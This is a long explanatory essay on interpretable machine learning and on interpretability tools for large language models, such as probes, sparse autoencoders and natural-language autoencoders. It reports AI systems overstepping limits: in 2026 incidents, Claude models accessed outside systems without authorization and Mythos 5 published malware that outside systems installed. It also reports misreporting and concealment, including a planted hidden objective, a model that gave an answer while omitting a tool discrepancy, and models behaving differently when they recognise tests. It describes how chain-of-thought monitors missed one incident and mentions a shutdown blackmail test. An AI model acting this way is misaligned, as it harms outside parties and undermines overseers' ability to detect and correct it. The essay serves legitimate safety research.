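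People may also disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a lending model that gave slightly worse scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, because such applicants have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they believed a lender should not punish people for having no debt. There was also a worry that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records every edit and can undo it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this will not stop a careless or malicious editor.

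### Why a readable model often exists

Caruana's results could have been luck, but Rudin argues more generally that accurate, readable models should be common. The argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that, for many datasets, very different models make about the same number of errors. He named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give different accounts of the same murder.

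The models that are nearly as good as the best one form the Rashomon set:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

A Rashomon set contains all the candidate models whose error exceeds the best candidate's by no more than the user will tolerate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) showed that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set must include simple models. If every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same outputs, then a large enough region of good models contains a simple one. Similarly, if no point in a country is more than five kilometres from a post office, any circular district with a radius of five kilometres contains a post office.

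Random outcomes tend to make the set of models that perform about as well as the best one large. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job, which is unknown when the prediction is made. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), complex models fit this randomness in the training data and then do worse on new cases. The analyst therefore has to choose among simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about as well as the best.

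Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. In 2018 FICO and several universities held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. On the loan data, seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, predicted between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent of outcomes correctly. A readable additive model scored highest, though its lead was within the normal variation between test samples. A decision tree that sorts applicants into seven groups reached about 72 per cent.

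The theory also shows why a simple model may be able to replace an opaque model even if it can't explain it. The opaque model's outputs follow a complicated formula exactly, with no randomness, so a simple imitation will probably get some of them wrong. Loan repayments are partly random, so the opaque model gets many of them wrong too, and a readable model only has to predict them equally well to replace it.

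A readable model may not exist for every problem, and where one exists, it may be hard to find. Rudin makes her claim mainly for tables of data with uncertain outcomes. Building a good readable model can also take more expert time and computation than training an opaque one.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a readable alternative to COMPAS. They used ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a program called CORELS, which produces lists of if-then rules. One of its lists predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

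1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions in the training data plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty that Angelino and colleagues used in their comparison with COMPAS, an extra rule had to cut the error by at least half a percentage point. The program discards groups of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list so far. When it stops, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

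Over ten test samples, rule lists of this kind were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tested random forests and other standard methods on the same data and found no significant differences in accuracy. The comparison with COMPAS alone does not show that readable models can match complex ones, because COMPAS is opaque due to its owner's secrecy, and Rudin believes it would be readable if published.

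COMPAS and the rule lists were both wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predicted arrests more often for black defendants than for white ones. With the rule list, anyone can see a likely reason, because it counts prior offences, and the black defendants had 4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for the white defendants. Readers can then argue about whether a court should use such a rule. A simpler model does not remove problems in the data, though, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that datasets of this type can contain many measurement biases and errors.

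Rudin also argues that COMPAS requires more than 130 answers about each defendant, which makes typing errors likely. COMPAS's maker, equivant, disputes similar figures. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it writes that most of the 137 items on its questionnaire concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so they would at least have to try one.

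### When there are too many features

An additive model with 56 graphs is readable with some patience. But Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 3,956 features and more than 4,400 terms. Rather than show all of it, they picked three patients and listed the six terms that had raised each one's risk the most.

A doctor who sees only such a list is in much the same position as one who sees SHAP scores for an opaque model. The list has the advantage that its numbers are the ones the model actually adds up, but a pattern like the asthma one could go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

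Related features make a model harder to read. One patient had a 93 per cent predicted chance of readmission, and the four largest terms were counts of the patient's hospital stays in total and in the last twelve, six and three months. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 points. Each term alone raises the odds of readmission by between about a quarter and a third, and together they triple the odds. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) proposes measuring such a group's joint contribution, which requires no retraining. This shortens the list a person has to read, provided someone has grouped the features sensibly.

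Rudin recommends using fewer features. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she maintains that such models are accurate enough for most problems with random outcomes.

### When features move together

If two features always go together in the training data, like income and postcode in the bank's records, an additive model can attribute the whole effect to either one or split it between them. It can even make one curve too steep and slope the other the opposite way to compensate, without changing its predictions for past applicants.

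*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) demonstrates the problem with artificial data. The outcome depended directly on three features, one of which was almost exactly the square of a fourth. A model trained on those three features had a typical error of 0.528. A model trained with the fourth feature in place of its near-square had an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Anyone who saw only the second model would conclude that the wrong feature drove the outcome.

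This weakens the conclusions a reader can draw about the world. It also makes faults harder to find, since a harmful effect may be spread thinly over several related curves. It does not refute Rudin's main claim, because each curve still correctly describes what the model computes.

One remedy, from *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), is to penalise related curves during training, so that the model uses one and drops the others. Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of curve is arbitrary, and that the remaining curves may still depend on each other in less obvious ways. They would instead show experts several equally good models. Rudin and colleagues already have software for this, which found 1,365 good small decision trees for the COMPAS data. A user can browse these for one that agrees with expert knowledge, but may pick one that confirms a prejudice. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*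 (2025) notes that researchers have hardly studied which of the many good models people should see.

A reader also needs to know whether a bump in a curve is real. Caruana and colleagues drew only approximate error bars, and they could not say whether the jump in pneumonia risk at age 86 reflected how doctors treated older patients or was due to chance. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops properly calibrated error bars for a widely used type of additive model, which should help people editing such a model avoid removing real effects.

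### Images and text

Additive models need input columns that mean something on their own, such as age. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless. Rudin's 2018 paper describes a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. The comparisons determine the answer, and the network was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was built from. The user still has to trust how the network measures similarity.

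A more recent approach first turns the image into a small table. For example, *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to describe each picture from a physics experiment as a mixture of a few basic patterns, and then fits an additive model with a curve for each pattern. This works best when an expert can recognise the patterns, such as the fringes in these pictures. Photographs of street scenes would be much harder to break down this way.

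Rudin's theory gives less reason to expect a simple substitute for such tasks, because they lack the randomness that makes many simple models competitive. A picture of a chair, for example, is always a picture of a chair. Rudin (2025) accepts that enormously complex neural networks now dominate image and language processing. Rudin and colleagues also allow exceptions to their preference for readable models when building one is impractical. Some researchers are trying to build readable language models, but nobody has a version of today's chatbots that fits on a sheet of paper.

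## The case for looking inside large models

Anyone who wants to know how a chatbot works has to study the opaque model itself. Supporters of this work argue that developers need to examine a model's activations because its answers and written reasoning may not show what causes its behavior. Amodei made this case in 2025, and Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, updated it in December 2026.

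### Why outputs may mislead

Amodei worries most about deception. A developer can ask a model whether it deceives people, but a deceptive model would answer no. Amodei compares this to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. He also thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

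Developers also look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey worries that this is becoming less reliable, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Lindsey's team then weakened the activation pattern that represented being tested, and the rate rose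 to about 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues caution that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in work of this kind. Still, a developer who saw only the original score would have thought the model much safer than it was.

### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest white-box tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To detect harmful requests, a developer runs the model on many harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula such as

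$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and $w$ contains a weight for each number. The constant $b$ shifts the weighted sum, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, as in the pneumonia model. The calculation is small enough for a developer to run constantly while the model works. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect it as it happens.

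A probe can only find a property that someone thought to label. To find out whether the model actually uses that property, a developer has to change the activations. One way is steering:

$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is usually the difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as prompts that mention a test and similar prompts that don't. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. For Sonnet 4.5, the vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

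### Sparse autoencoders

Developers often don't know in advance which properties to look for. In principle, they could work out what each of a network's neurons, the units that produce the individual numbers in an activation, responds to. This worked for some neurons in image networks. Amodei mentions a car detector that responded when wheel detectors were active lower in the picture. In language models, however, most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Amodei attributes this to superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons.

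A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active items, called features, from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Each number $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. In the basic version, training minimises

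$$\mathcal{L}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activating many features or activating them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two penalties.

A toy network with two neurons shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the dictionary contains "dog" as (1, 0), "snow" as (0, 1) and "husky" as (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.7, 0.7) could be "husky" at strength 1 or a blend of "dog" and "snow" at strength 0.7 each. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the blend has a total strength of 1.4 rather than 1, so the penalty favors "husky". This relies on the assumption that networks tend to use few concepts at a time, which could be wrong in a particular case.

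Features come without labels, so researchers or language models look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Developers can also use features to steer a model. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

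### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they produce an answer. An attribution graph estimates this for one prompt at a time. For a feature of strength $f_i$ and a possible next word to which the model gives the score $y$, a simple estimate of the feature's effect is

$$\text{effect}_i\approx f_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

The second factor is a gradient, as in a saliency map, but for a feature instead of a pixel. Similar estimates between pairs of features give the links in the graph. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". A researcher can check this path by suppressing the "Texas" feature and seeing whether the answer changes.

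Groups of features that work together are called circuits. By April 2025, researchers had found only a small number, mostly by hand, but Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

Many developers of these tools hoped to explain whole networks. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as completely specifying a network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). A developer with such a specification could look for a hidden goal much as a programmer looks for the line in a bank's program that sets an income limit.

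In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this goal. Nanda and colleagues, who belong to the team, write that progress had disappointed them. SAEs reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that reason at length and use other software over many steps, and the behaviour that matters most now often comes from such models.

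Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how well the SAEs rebuilt activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The researchers learned more when they tried SAEs on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, they recommend collecting examples of it rather than using SAEs.

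They now start from a problem, such as finding a goal that someone has planted in a model, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, probing and steering. The example they follow is the Sonnet 4.5 case, because steering worked there even though Lindsey's team understood the network very incompletely.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He stresses developers' growing need to investigate misbehaviour, catch it as it happens, and predict how training will affect later models, whereas Google's researchers put more stress on what reverse-engineering had failed to deliver. He also wants to study models at levels of abstraction other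 than features and circuits.

Both changes are consistent with Amodei's argument that developers need to see inside their models. But the results on circuits had made him feel that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and 20 months later his own company's team had turned towards nearer-term work. Partial tools can find faults, but they are poorly suited to showing that a model has none. A full specification might have done that, and some researchers are still trying to get one. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, puts their number at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Nanda and colleagues regard this work as one bet among several and would judge it by its practical results too.

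### Tools that turn activations into words

People still have to interpret the features that an SAE finds. Several newer tools put the contents of an activation directly into words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the concepts a model is poised to express at a given point, including some that never appear in its output. The lens relies on gradients averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) found that sorting activations into groups and discarding the bad groups gives more reliable results.

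An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. To get training activations for which the right answer is already known, researchers can give the other model an instruction, such as to discuss a paradox in quantum mechanics, and record activations from the conversation. The oracle receives an activation and a question about the other model's behaviour, and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

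Someone has to think of the question to put to an oracle, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording it could shift their oracles' test scores by about 10 per cent. The question can also contain a hint that lets the oracle produce a plausible guess without using any information from the activation.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) does not need a question. Like an SAE, it learns by compressing an activation and rebuilding it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study, and train them by repeating three steps:

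1. Describe. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words.
2. Rebuild. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a new activation, $AR(z)$.
3. Reward. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, so descriptions that preserve more information become more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same error.

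Together they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-AR(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their finished NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8, so a good part of what is in the activations does not survive the translation.

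The formula doesn't require the description to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude, and they penalised the verbalizer if it drifted too far from its starting point. They checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, which suggests it was using the ordinary meaning of the words.

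The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information in a description. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model later used to end the couplet. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two sets of activations made it end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

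This could have happened just because the steering made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids that problem. Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers incurred a penalty. The resulting steering vector made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, although the edit had not named any number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably on the public version of the model.

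### The auditing game

These experiments involve behaviour that researchers could already see, whereas an alignment audit has to find a hidden fault. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this task into a game. They trained a model with a deliberately planted fault, called a model organism, and asked teams who did not know what the fault was to find it.

The planted objective was to please reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The documents listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these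 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and inspected the model with SAEs. According to Amodei, some of them used interpretability tools productively. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much those tools contributed, because every team that could look inside the model could also read the documents from which it had learned the objective.

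Later work made this problem clearer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may have been mainly an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating text. A developer who suspects the training data can search it directly, and an outside auditor may not have access to it.

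Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and gave it different combinations of tools. An investigation succeeded if the report established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon. With the NLA, the investigator could find this root cause without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and found that the NLA's description of the activations mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA also raised the success rate when the investigator had access to all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in either case. It found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that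 connected them.

The advantage disappeared in one condition, when the investigator could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. It found them almost immediately, and the NLA was, if anything, a distraction. The investigator did worse when it also had the later training data, because it wrongly assumed that the fault came from there and searched there. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of separate habits that the investigator discovered.

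Two of the researchers' choices may have favoured the NLA. They trained it on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the overall objective, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the older rules undervalued it, and checked the new rules against their own grading of 22 reports. These results also concern a single planted objective, whereas AuditBench covers 56 trained models.

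### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to find test awareness that the model did not express. When researchers write that a model "believes" it is in a test, they mean, at a minimum, that its activations represent the situation as a test and that this may affect its behavior.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

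To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from the model's responses in each transcript. They generated a description of the activation at each token and used another language model to judge whether the description referred to a test. A transcript counted as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. They compared these transcripts with conversations from real use, including 50 in which Anthropic staff used the programming tool Claude Code.

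| | Signs of test awareness in NLA descriptions | Test awareness in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Real use (50 Claude Code transcripts) | 2 transcripts, or 4 per cent | |
| Tests (16 sets) | Above 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 sets | Above 5 per cent in 1 set |

In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing tests, so it was reasonable for the descriptions to mention them. The researchers use 4 per cent as a rough estimate of the noise level, based on two transcripts, so we could learn little from a set of tests only slightly above 5 per cent.

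Experiments that changed how much a situation resembled a test provide better evidence. When researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards test awareness, the NLA measure rose on all six sets of tests they tried, and it fell when they steered the model away. They also rewrote the prompts in 11 sets to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

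So the measure responds to the right things, but it doesn't show how strongly the model believes that it is in a test. If 20 per cent of transcripts count as aware, it doesn't follow that the model sees a 20 per cent chance that it is being tested. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words did, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that probes, or asking the model afterwards, might work too. They prefer NLAs to asking because a model might answer dishonestly, or might realise only when asked that it had been in a test.

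The same audit also helped debug the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In the five conversations the researchers studied, each with a different language, the NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model used it and almost never referred to other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat small, irrelevant clues as signs of the user's native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found such examples. These examples are evidence independent of the NLA, so they support the explanation more strongly than a plausible description would.

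The descriptions can require a lot of interpretation, as another case shows. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a programming tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their conclusion is reasonable, but someone who expected deception could have read the same descriptions less charitably.

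Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLA descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has just read. They trust themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and they use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they test with other methods. The verbalizer is an opaque language model, so it might add its own inferences, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). In those cases a simpler tool such as a probe might do better. Running NLAs on every token of a long transcript is also impractical.

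### The 2026 incident investigations

In 2026, investigators needed to know what models had represented about their situation during incidents that affected real people. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

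The same uncertainty arose in a separate group of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The instructions in all of these exercises said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, since the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning.

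After a fuller investigation, Anthropic decided it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it from there.

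Most of the evidence for the new view came from black-box experiments. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real following only 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it received an unambiguous message that it was on the real internet.

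The investigators then used NLAs and a template lens to look for differences between what Mythos 5 had written and what its activations contained. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. Of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19 per cent) had NLA descriptions suggesting that it was real.

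Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The 19 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLAs would describe a simulated network as real. An activation might also represent a payment page as realistic without representing the whole environment as real.

Descriptions of the model's answers to later questions raise a similar difficulty. The NLA consistently described the model as rationalising in 4 per cent of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may have been describing only the text. Another model in the investigation, which had broken into outsiders' systems, provided a useful comparison. The same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model continued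 with its task after indicating that it would not attack real targets. The investigators found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

The internal evidence therefore added modest support to a conclusion the investigators had mostly reached by other means. They say they trust the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. They also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the training data and the behaviour of earlier models, but did not find a single root cause.

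However, the investigation supports Lindsey's concern about written reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its newer live monitors, which block dangerous actions as a model attempts them, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

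## The case for relying on tests instead of explanations

A hospital can measure how often a model is right without knowing how it works. Some researchers argue that trust should rest on such measurements, and that also requiring an explanation can do harm. They make this argument most fully about medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain.

### The argument from medicine

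Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 for relying on tests instead of explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure how it works. London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, so London thinks it unreasonable to demand that a medical model explain its results when medicine often can't explain its own treatments.

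Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than people who weren't.

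London therefore puts accuracy first. A less accurate diagnostic model misses more disease and sends more healthy people for further tests, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. He adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque, since the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be what led to the decision. A hospital can also measure a model's errors more easily than a doctor's.

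London agrees with Caruana that the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data correctly predicts who would die under the usual care, but he draws a different lesson from it. He concludes that the hospital should settle what decision the model is for and then test it on that decision.

That is good advice, but it would have been hard to follow here. A trial that let the model decide admissions could have revealed the fault, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home. A doctor who read the additive model's graph could spot the problem before anyone was in danger.

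### What the tests would involve

London wants regulators to approve models for specific uses, as they do drugs. Developers would name a model's intended task, test it on several groups of patients, and look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. They would then run a prospective trial, which follows new patients from the start, and compare the results with those of standard care. They would keep checking the model after release, because clinical conditions change.

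Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, which describes how current explanations fail and can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on rigorous internal and external validation, and they caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same source as its training data, and external validation uses cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

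In the newsgroup experiment, external validation on web pages from elsewhere exposed the classifier that had learned accidental clues, without any explanation. The developers learned from the explanations the words responsible, which they needed to know to repair the classifier. A buyer who only had to choose between the two classifiers could have relied on the test alone.

Other critics think that a bad explanation is worse than none. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations shed little light on an opaque model but make people wrongly believe they understand it better. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against letting opaque algorithms act autonomously, but not against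 all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Developers can also run stress tests, which use inputs designed to make a model fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When researchers showed such models only one of the two sentences, the models could still get the answer right. The models must have been using a shortcut, because the answer depends on both sentences. The researchers learned this without looking inside the models, but somebody first had to think of hiding a sentence. Lee and colleagues observe that people often discover such flaws by chance or intuition.

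After releasing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, developers usually check them with automated monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a language model reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, so that the developer can block an action before it causes harm. A monitor can also pass a worrying case to a person, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains.

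### Can anyone summarise a terabyte?

A true explanation of a large language model might also be too long to use. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made this argument in May 2025, shortly after Amodei published his essay calling for more interpretability research. They were criticizing mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for what it does.

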